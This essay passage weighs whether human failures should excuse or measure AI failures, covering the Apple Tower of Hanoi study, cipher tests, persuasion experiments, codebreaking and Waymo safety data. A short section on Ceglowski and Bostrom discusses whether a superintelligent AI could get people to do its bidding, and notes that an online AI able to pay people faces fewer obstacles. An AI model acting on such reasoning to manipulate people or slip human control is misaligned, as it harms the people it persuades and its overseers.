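The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so it gets long quickly. To move eight discs, you move the top seven out of the way, move the largest, and then move the seven back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

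The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others. They analysed 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) but couldn't run code. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

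On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. With reasoning switched on, Claude almost always solved the five-disc puzzle. It solved the seven-disc puzzle in a little under 80 per cent of attempts and the eight-disc puzzle almost never. Its first mistake with eight discs usually came around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

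Three other results helped persuade Shojaee and colleagues that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more working, but close to the point of collapse they began to write less, though they had plenty of their allowance left. Claude, oddly, sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. And when the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

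### "That's why we invented computers"

Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that people fail too. He asked how many humans could correctly work out a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi. He thought many could, but that many others would lack the patience and conscientiousness, and nobody would say those people were unable to reason. He wrote, "Reasoning for ten steps is still reasoning." Apple's team tested only models, so their study doesn't show how many people would complete even 255 moves.

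In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus conceded that many people go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and he called this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument. But he replied, "that's why we invented computers", and argued that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved the puzzle with a computer program in 1957. In a second post, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accused his opponents of a "bait and switch" for promising an AGI that will revolutionise the world and then asking for credit because humans make errors too.

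That accusation is fair against anyone who has said both things. Somebody who needs 255 correct moves also has no use for a system that goes wrong at move 40, however many people would do the same. But that concerns whether the system is good enough for the task, and the excusing argument was about whether it is intelligent. Simon's program solved the puzzle perfectly, and nobody thinks it was more intelligent than the people who get lost. If flawless execution is neither enough to make a program intelligent nor necessary for a person to be, a language model's mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi can't by themselves settle whether it is intelligent. Marcus can define AGI so that it requires a computer's reliability, but then no human being has general intelligence either, and he means something different by the term than Chen and colleagues do.

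Marcus also used a dismissing argument that is hard to reconcile with his concession. The Guardian ran a version of his article under a headline about AI systems that break down over "puzzles a child can do". He wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice, but he didn't say with how many discs. He advised beginners to start with just a few, and the models could also solve it with a few.

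Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead researchers, told Marcus that, judging by the models' written working, "their process is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh's evidence was that giving the models the procedure hadn't helped. Mirzadeh also said the team was not arguing that machines have limits and people don't. Marcus added that when people fail the puzzle, it is often for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it.

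Those claims concern the kind of failure, and they are much more relevant to intelligence than the argument about standards. The remark about gigabytes is the weaker of the two, because most of that storage holds what the model learned in training, and a person's brain also stores far more than the person can keep in mind at once. It is fairer to say that a model can refer back to every move it has written down, so we should compare it with a person who has pencil and paper.

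### Length, tedium and code

Critics of the study offered more ordinary explanations for the collapse, the simplest being that the answers were too long to write. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for thirteen discs would take about 80,000 tokens, more than the models' limit, and Apple's first version went up to twenty discs. The objection is correct for thirteen or more discs, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their revised paper. However, the eight-disc solution has 255 moves and would take only about 2,500 tokens, so length can't explain the failure there. Marcus made this point, and Shojaee and colleagues add in the revised paper that the first wrong move comes long before the end.

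Goedecke had a subtler explanation. When he gave some of Apple's prompts to DeepSeek-R1, the model worked out that ten discs need 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and spent the rest of its effort looking for a shortcut. Goedecke argued that beyond eight or nine discs, "the skill being investigated silently changes" from working through the sequence to finding a way to avoid it. This would explain why the models wrote less working as the puzzles got harder. Researchers have since studied this reaction. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to look for signs of "context anxiety" and to measure models' estimates of how much effort a task will take.

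If Goedecke is right, the results for ten discs resemble the Uzbek peasants' answers to Luria, where an observer mistook a refusal for an inability. But he looked at the working of only one model, and he said he would concede if other models behaved differently. His explanation also explains little about the results for eight discs, where he thought the models were still trying.

A person faced with 1,023 moves would probably write a program. *Hanoi Turned Upside Down*, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, makes this case. Its writer knows the procedure but would get lost somewhere in a fifteen-disc solution, and so wouldn't think of listing the moves by hand. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always got fifteen discs right when they had to write a program instead of a list of moves.

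Lawsen wrote "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" partly with Claude Opus 4. It spread widely before he explained, as the AI news site The Decoder reported, that it was a joke full of errors. Marcus wrote about this with pleasure in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the result about programs doesn't depend on the rest of Lawsen's paper, and Marcus had already accepted that models can solve some of the puzzles with code.

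He and Apple's team deny that it matters. Both compare the models to a student who complains about having to do integration by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. The comparison is good because programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, and a model may simply remember one. But the same fact weakens the experiment in which Apple gave the models the procedure. As Goedecke pointed out, the models already knew it, so we shouldn't expect a reminder to help.

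Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying a procedure also hadn't helped with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the procedure they supplied for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search, in which the solver tries each legal move and backs out of dead ends. Carrying out the search by hand takes far more steps than the solution itself, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow instructions.

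Lawrence Chan, another critic of the paper, asked why we should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbot apps come with a tool for running code. If we want to know what an AI product can do, we should test it with its tools. But Apple's team wanted to know whether the model could follow a long process correctly without them, so it was reasonable to take them away.

None of these objections addresses River Crossing. Apple's team made a mistake here as well, since the three-person boat they describe is too small for six or more pairs, and they have dropped those cases. But Claude failed with three pairs, typically by the fourth of 11 trips, and a solution that short is neither too long nor too tedious to write out. Lawsen's paper argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, which would partly explain the failure. A simple rule determines each move in the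 Tower of Hanoi, while some other puzzles require a search among many options. Apple's team suspected that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If so, the River Crossing failure is the study's best evidence that the models relied on familiar patterns, though it has received far less attention than the Tower of Hanoi results.

### What later tests found

Apple's test combined working out a plan with carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later tried to separate the two in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by removing the need to plan. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written working, even the best model's accuracy in that experiment fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

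Sinha and colleagues also found that models made more errors after the researchers planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. They contrast this with people, who typically improve at a task with practice, though they tested no people. Making the models bigger didn't fix this, but letting them reason in writing did. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one go, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. If Sinha and colleagues are right about people, this was a real difference between those models and people, but it disappeared within one generation of models.

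Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three reasoning models for the first moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution. They varied how many moves they asked for, shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's study. The results fitted a formula in which small errors in the model's attention (the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier text) build up until they cross a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

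A good fit doesn't prove that this is the mechanism, and another of their results supports Apple's side. On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt forced it to use one method throughout, the formula worked again. Switching between methods is roughly what Mirzadeh meant by an illogical process.

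Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99 per cent of the time. It will then solve five discs in 73 per cent of attempts, seven in 28 per cent and eight in 8 per cent. Its success rate falls sharply even though it is no worse at any single move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and still found sharp drops, often of more than 50 per cent. The paper argues that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that abrupt drops indicate pattern matching. But it also contains the formula used above, which predicts an abrupt drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

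A steady rate of slips doesn't explain Claude's results either. At a steady rate, a model that gets through 127 moves in a little under 80 per cent of attempts should get through 255 in about 60 per cent, but Claude hardly ever did. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, whether because errors build up, it changed its method or it stopped working through the moves properly.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) later removed the long record altogether in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a twenty-disc puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and used a fresh model call for each, giving it only what it needed for that move. The software discarded answers that showed signs of confusion and kept collecting answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. The system made no mistakes, and small models without reasoning were good enough.

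The voting makes this possible. If a model is right with probability *p*, and its wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins by *k* votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With *p* at 99 per cent and a lead of four votes, the system goes wrong about once in a hundred million moves, so it has a 99 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is why the software also discarded suspicious answers.

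So the models could choose the right moves but couldn't keep doing so in one long stretch. Defenders can call this limit an auxiliary factor, since it disappears when the conditions change. Sceptics can reply that keeping track of a long process is part of reasoning, and that Meyerson's software did this part for the model. Both descriptions fit the evidence. But later evidence counts against the broader conclusion that many readers drew from Apple's paper, that language models can't really reason. Such models have since solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, which is hard to explain if their reasoning fails after a few dozen steps.

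Some machine failures have no human counterpart. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave people and models 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 per cent. Three people are a small sample, but the lowest scorer got 94.1 per cent, so the reply that most people can't do these tasks either doesn't work here. The results are good evidence that mid-2026 models lacked some visual ability that people have, though they don't show that the models lacked intelligence in general.

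### What we already know about people

The argument from background evidence would apply even if a person and a machine gave exactly the same answers. Maudlin makes it most fully in his comment at Daily Nous, which draws a comparison to shopping for fruit among convincing fakes. He describes the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which has to take account of everything we know, such as whether a person who answers well is holding a phone. When another reader asked whether any performance could by itself persuade him that a system very unlike us was intelligent, he replied, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not."

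The logic is sound, and it also applies to failures. In the invented test described earlier, 90 per cent of those who lack an ability fail, as do 30 per cent of those who have it. If you are 50 per cent sure that a machine has the ability, its failure should lower that to 25 per cent, but if you are 99 per cent sure that a colleague has it, you should still be 97 per cent sure after she fails. You have applied the same rule to both, so reaching very different conclusions is not a double standard.

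But this only works if the background facts are relevant, and Maudlin doesn't say how to tell which ones are. He lists the facts that AI systems are not organic, did not grow up and never went to school. A reasonable test is whether a fact changes how likely the behaviour would be without the ability. The phone passes this test, and so does the possibility that a model met the question in training. It is much less clear that being organic does. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But natural selection also works on what animals do, whatever goes on inside them, so having evolved doesn't obviously guarantee the right inner process.

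The background assumptions also change as evidence accumulates. Maudlin's lookup table can't explain how a model solves a previously unsolved problem, because nobody could have put the answer in the table. Some other unintelligent process might have produced the solution, but a sceptic has to say what it was.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a published reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, takes the asymmetry further. He argues that because we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, we have no rival to the explanation that people are intelligent. We do know that language models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", and he thinks this explains their behaviour without intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

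No machine could meet that condition, because its mechanism produces everything it does. People would presumably fail it too if we had a complete account of the brain, since that account would explain everything we say and do. We wouldn't conclude from that that nobody had ever been intelligent. The phrase "token prediction" also describes what a model produces but very little of how it arrives at it. To predict the next line of a correct proof, a system might have to work out the proof. Vannacci accepts that the steps inside a model, which we would need to know about, are hard to retrace.

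### "People are parrots too"

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to such comparisons on moral grounds. She co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that use statistics to string words together without reference to their meaning. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted on Twitter that he and everyone reading were stochastic parrots too. Bender thinks this kind of reply demeans people. She told New York magazine in 2023 that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they lower their view of themselves to match.

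This is a good objection to Altman's remark, which gives no evidence about people or machines and equates the two only by lowering the estimate of people. It is also a good one against Alexander's use of Luria's peasants and of the anonymous post about people with low IQ scores, since neither is good evidence of what those people can do.

But the excusing argument requires only that people fail particular tasks, not that they are parrots. The best evidence of such failures comes from graduate students at Stanford and staff at Harvard Medical School, and reporting that most of them got a probability question wrong doesn't insult them. An unflattering description of human thought can still be true. Someone can believe that people understand what they say and deserve respect whatever they score, and also that most of them would lose their place in a list of 255 moves.

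## The case against using human limits as the measure

Defenders who cite human failures and critics who cite human successes both use people as the measure of a machine. On a third view, this is a mistake, because what people find easy, hard or impossible depends on how they evolved and what they practise, and machines came about in a different way. This view counts against all four arguments, especially the ceiling argument that if no human can do something, no machine can either.

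Turing raised the point in 1950 as an objection to his own imitation game. If a man tried to pass himself off as a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Likewise, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. Turing thought this objection very strong, and answered only that we needn't worry about it if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. On that answer, passing would count in a machine's favour, even though a machine might fail only because it isn't human-like.

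### Moravec on easy and hard tasks

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that we see and move without noticing the effort because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and he thought it seems difficult mainly because we aren't yet very good at it.

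If he was right, "any child can do it" is not evidence that a task is simple, since a child picking up a cup uses abilities that took a very long time to evolve. A machine could also play chess well without having whatever makes good chess players rare among people.

Moravec's observation has a mixed record as a forecast. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* describes a time when it was easy to list measurable tasks at which people far outperformed machines, such as recognising objects in photographs, solving common-sense problems and passing the bar exam. People find the first two easy and the third hard, and machines have caught up on all three. But the pattern still holds for some tasks. In 2026, models did far worse than people at counting tangled loops and at some other visual tasks. Human difficulty is therefore a poor guide to machine difficulty, whether we expect the two to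 match or to be opposites.

### Predicting errors from training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed asking instead what problem a system developed to solve. They note that Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds and have to find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better when a task is common in such text and when the right answer is a likely string of words, even if neither factor should matter.

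One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The researchers gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, 100 coded sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts. They told it the shift and showed it an example each time.

| Shift | Where it appears in ordinary text | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
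|---|---|---|
| 1 | The obvious first example in explanations of ciphers | 82% |
| 2 | Rarely | 2% |
| 3 | Accounts of Julius Caesar, who used it | 76% |
| 13 | Online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers | At least 50% |
| The other 21 | Rarely | Under 3% |

A person who can decode shifts of one and three can decode a shift of two, because the method is the same. If a person scored 82 per cent on a shift of one and 76 per cent on a shift of three, we could safely conclude that they knew the method, but the same conclusion about GPT-4 would have been wrong. GPT-4's results also didn't follow the order of difficulty we would expect for people. Larger shifts involve more counting, yet GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of two.

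The likelihood of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of those with their words in an improbable order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

In a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded text, so the first term on the right should determine the answer. But a model estimates that term imperfectly, which leaves several candidates, and the second term, how likely the sentence is in general, then affects the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct but odd sentence seems to fit the code ten times better than a wrong but ordinary one, and that the ordinary one is a hundred times more common. The model will then rate the wrong sentence ten times more probable. GPT-4's errors were often fluent: it decoded "Well, it was not exactly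 planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, and said they weren't calling any of them impossible. They concluded that "we should not evaluate LLMs as if they are humans". Tests for people are designed to find the weaknesses people have. Nobody designing a cipher test for people, for example, would think to check whether someone who could manage shifts of one and three could also manage a shift of two.

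A year later, the same researchers tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model did about as well on the rare versions of the original tasks as on the common ones. The gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For instance, when the words to be sorted all began with *i*, the model was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also wrote much more working to form acronyms from words' second letters than from their first, although it got almost every answer right in both cases.

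McCoy and colleagues say that their theory predicts both the improvement and the remaining weakness, because o1 was trained to reason but presumably also to predict text. That is reasonable, but a theory that can explain either result is of limited use for forecasting unless researchers can use it to specify in advance how much each kind of training will matter. Both models are now several generations old, and these scores don't describe current ones. The advice to look at a system's training still holds, but following it makes human habits somewhat relevant, since models learn mostly from text about things people do.

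### Einstein's cat and the emus

The ceiling argument fails as a general rule, but someone can still argue for a ceiling on a particular ability. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski did so in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words. He was arguing against the fear that a machine far more intelligent than people could make them do anything.

He said that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, however much Hawking knew about cats. An AI on a server would be in a similar position, since it too would have to get its way by talking. Having a working body might not be enough either. Einstein had one, but he would have had to use force on an unwilling cat, and "the cat could do pretty well for itself". Large groups of people can fail too. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus, but the emus scattered and the campaign failed.

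Ceglowski accepted that no physical law prevents a machine from being more intelligent than we are. He compared us with cheetahs, which might look like the fastest things possible to someone who had never seen a motorcycle. He argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, and said only that an AI "might struggle" to get what it wanted from us.

That much is true, but his examples give little reason to expect the struggle. People get cats into carriers every day, with food or a towel. Talking to a cat fails because cats don't understand speech, which isn't a problem with people. The army's defeat by the emus shows only that one method failed on one occasion. Hunters had helped to wipe out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island about a century earlier.

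Ceglowski's argument from *Gilligan's Island*, the television comedy about castaways, is better. The castaways include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. Similarly, he says, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if you left them on a desert island. What anyone can achieve depends on tools, suppliers and other people's knowledge. This dependence is a real obstacle to a machine cut off from the world, but much less of one to a machine that can go online and pay people to do things.

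### The village idiot and Einstein

Ceglowski's main target was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom drew on a picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that the village idiot and Einstein would be at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence with room for mice, chimpanzees and every mind that someone could build, although we tend to think of the two as opposite extremes. His reason was that their brains are about the same size, grew from nearly the same genes and run at the same speed. Bostrom inferred that a machine might take a long time to reach the village idiot's level but overtake Einstein soon afterwards.

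On this view, the best human performance is no more a natural limit than a cheetah's top speed is. Ceglowski partly agrees, saying that the cleverest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and that we don't know how to find out. But he also suggests that human intelligence may be a trade-off, and that a much cleverer mind might be crippled by despair.

The weak point in this picture is its single scale of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that intelligence isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar complaint about the linear model of intelligence. However, we can avoid a general scale by taking one task at a time and asking how far apart ordinary and outstanding people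 are, and how much better than both it is possible to do.

How quickly machines cross the range of human ability depends on the task. Chess programs were playing amateurs in tournaments in 1967 but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so they took thirty years to cross a range that Bostrom's picture suggests they would cross quickly. Progress in difficult mathematics was faster. When *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* appeared, the new reasoning models could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to be extremely hard even for specialists. By September 2026 models had reached 94 per cent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who was scoring old forecasts about AI.

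### Limits in people and limits in the task

To judge a ceiling argument, we need to know why people fail. If they fail because of human limits such as memory, lifespan or speed, a machine may not have the same problem. If the task itself is the obstacle, because information is missing, the system is chaotic or a theorem rules out a solution, machines will fail too.

The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes a project in Paris that uses AI to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Its leader, Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra, told AFP that "no human being could process such a quantity". That is true only because people don't live long enough. A scholar who transcribed 20 pages every working day would get through about 5,000 a year and finish in 2,000 years. But the pages are readable, and a thousand such scholars could transcribe them all in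 two years.

A cipher can illustrate a limit in the task. Suppose a general encodes a four-letter message as KRZB by shifting each letter by its own random amount, and uses the list of shifts only once. If the shifts were 3, 3, 14 and 24, the message was HOLD. If they were 5, 9, 8 and 23, it was FIRE. There are 456,976 possible lists of shifts, all equally likely, and each turns KRZB into a different four-letter string. The coded word contains no information about the message beyond its length, so more intelligence or a faster computer wouldn't help. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that this kind of cipher is unbreakable. If the general had instead shifted all the letters of a long message by the same amount, there would be only 25 shifts to try, and normally only one would produce readable text.

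Chaotic systems limit forecasters in a less absolute way. Suppose small errors in measuring today's weather double every two days. To extend a forecast by 20 days without losing accuracy, you would have to measure today's weather about a thousand times more precisely (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A better forecaster can still see somewhat further ahead, but each extra day requires a larger increase in precision than the last.

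Mathematical proofs set the firmest limits, but only on exactly what they describe. No person or machine can solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi in fewer than 1,023 moves. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop, but a machine can still do this for many programs.

The same question applies to predictions that machines will keep lagging behind people. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests for AI, expected humans to remain more efficient than AI, which is a claim about how machines learn, not about the puzzles.

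If everyone who attempts a task gets stuck at the same point, the task may allow nothing better, or they may all be limited by having human brains. Human failure alone doesn't show which, so a good ceiling argument needs other evidence, such as Shannon's proof.

### Debate champions

Narayanan and Kapoor propose their ceiling because they think most real tasks don't depend on high-speed calculation, and that in many of them chance sets a limit people have nearly reached. They accept that machines have far outstripped people at chess, but put this down to speed. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

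Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since run a large test of persuasion, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a person or an AI, without telling them which it was. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

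Ordinary people working as persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. The debate champions moved it by 8.3 points, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6. The gap between ordinary persuaders and champions was therefore smaller than the gap between champions and the AI systems, as Yudkowsky's picture would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and even the best was 4 points below the AI.

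To find out what was holding people back, the researchers then invited the debaters to practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of practice, 43 returning debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under these limits, down from around 37.

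The debaters were limited by how fast people can think of facts and type them. The rules of the experiment slowed them further, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. When the AI had to write as little as the coached debaters, it did no better than they did, so the results don't show that it had better arguments. Accuracy doesn't explain its advantage either, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

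*AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. This experiment counts against the idea that speed rarely matters outside games, but it doesn't show that the persuasion prediction is false or soon will be, because agreeing with a policy in a survey isn't acting against your own interests. The researchers also had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily.

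Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, so we can't tell whether an AI would out-persuade a friend, a family doctor or a good salesman in person.

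There is less evidence on forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander put one question about the period up to 2040 to two AI forecasting systems, which gave probabilities of 7 and 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, said 5 to 10 per cent. These similar forecasts could mean either that people and machines are both close to the limit of what anyone can know, or that the machines have reached the human level and are still improving. To tell which, we would have to test both on the same large set of questions with known answers, since a score of 85 per cent means little without knowing how hard the questions were.

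### Ciphers that nobody had solved

The fact that nobody has done a task is much weaker evidence of a limit than the fact that nobody can do it, as codebreaking in 2026 showed. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The letter, about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. The Straits Times reports that Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period.

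Those 200 years are less impressive than they sound, because the letter stayed secret when nobody had spent the time on it. It had sat ignored in an online archive. Without digital tools, the job could have taken a person weeks instead of six hours, but it was hardly impossible. Church said that "what AI mostly brings is persistence", and that historians have more important problems to solve.

A list of unsolved ciphers kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, is better evidence, because a community of enthusiasts works on such puzzles for pleasure. Tomokiyo told AFP that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September, apparently with ease. Anyone who argued in August that machines couldn't solve these ciphers because people hadn't would have been wrong about most of them within two months. But Tomokiyo also expects some to remain unsolved for years, because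 the AI has less relevant data to work with. If a message is short enough and nothing else in the same code survives, several solutions may fit it equally well, as they do with KRZB, and no machine will be able to determine which is right.

Codebreaking suits machines because it is usually obvious when a solution is right. A wrong key to a long message almost always produces gibberish, so a machine can try thousands of keys until one works. A teacher deciding how to handle a difficult child, or a government choosing a pension policy, may wait years for a result and never learn what the alternative would have done. We can therefore infer little about how well a machine would make those decisions from the fact that it beats people at codebreaking.

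## The case for comparing with whoever would otherwise do the work

When the decision is whether to use a machine, the relevant comparison is with the person or system that would otherwise do the job. A hospital manager choosing between a translation program and an interpreter needs to know which will serve the patients better. The manager can decide that without knowing whether the program is intelligent or how well the best conceivable translator would do.

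Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed a version of this test in *The Best Available Human Standard* (One Useful Thing, 2023). He asked whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do a better job than the best person "actually able to help in a particular situation". He thought an experienced co-founder would help a new business more than GPT-4 would, but that most people with an idea for a business can't get such a co-founder. He said much the same about coaching for managers, and admitted that he had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard in either case. He didn't think the AI of 2023 could yet do education, health care or mental health work well or safely. But people were already using it for all three, and he wanted experts to study the results quickly because many people have no human available to help them.

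Having nobody to ask is sometimes better than asking a machine. Someone with chest pain and no doctor might go to an emergency department if they had nobody to ask, but stay at home if a chatbot said it was indigestion. To apply Mollick's test properly, we have to ask what people would do without the machine and how that would turn out.

Mollick also wrote that "AI makes mistakes all the time, but so do people." This has the same gaps as the excusing argument when it is used to argue about intelligence, but it is a sound premise in a decision, because anyone who rejects a machine for its mistakes will get the alternative's mistakes instead. We then need to know how often each option goes wrong and how much its errors cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gets 2 letters in 100 wrong and a clerk gets 5 wrong. The clerk misspells names, which costs £10 each time to put right,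 and the program sends money to the wrong people, which costs £500 each time. For every 100 letters, the clerk's errors cost £50 and the program's cost £1,000.

The alternative may also be another machine. Someone who needs to multiply seven-digit numbers could use a calculator, so "Neither can most people" is a poor reason to let a chatbot do it unaided. For decisions like this, Marcus is right that machines should do better than people.

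### Crashes per mile

Researchers have studied the choice of human comparison most thoroughly for driverless cars. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities and publishes its own comparison with local drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re have also worked together to compare insurance claims.

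| Who produced the figure | Human comparison | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | All drivers in the same areas, on surface streets | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| IIHS | All drivers in the same areas | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | Drivers of recent car models | About 25 million | 90% fewer claims for bodily injury |

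Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

Crash rates are easy to get wrong. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless car that goes 100 miles and then collides with somebody has done as well as they did, yet it will look twice as dangerous if you compare its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

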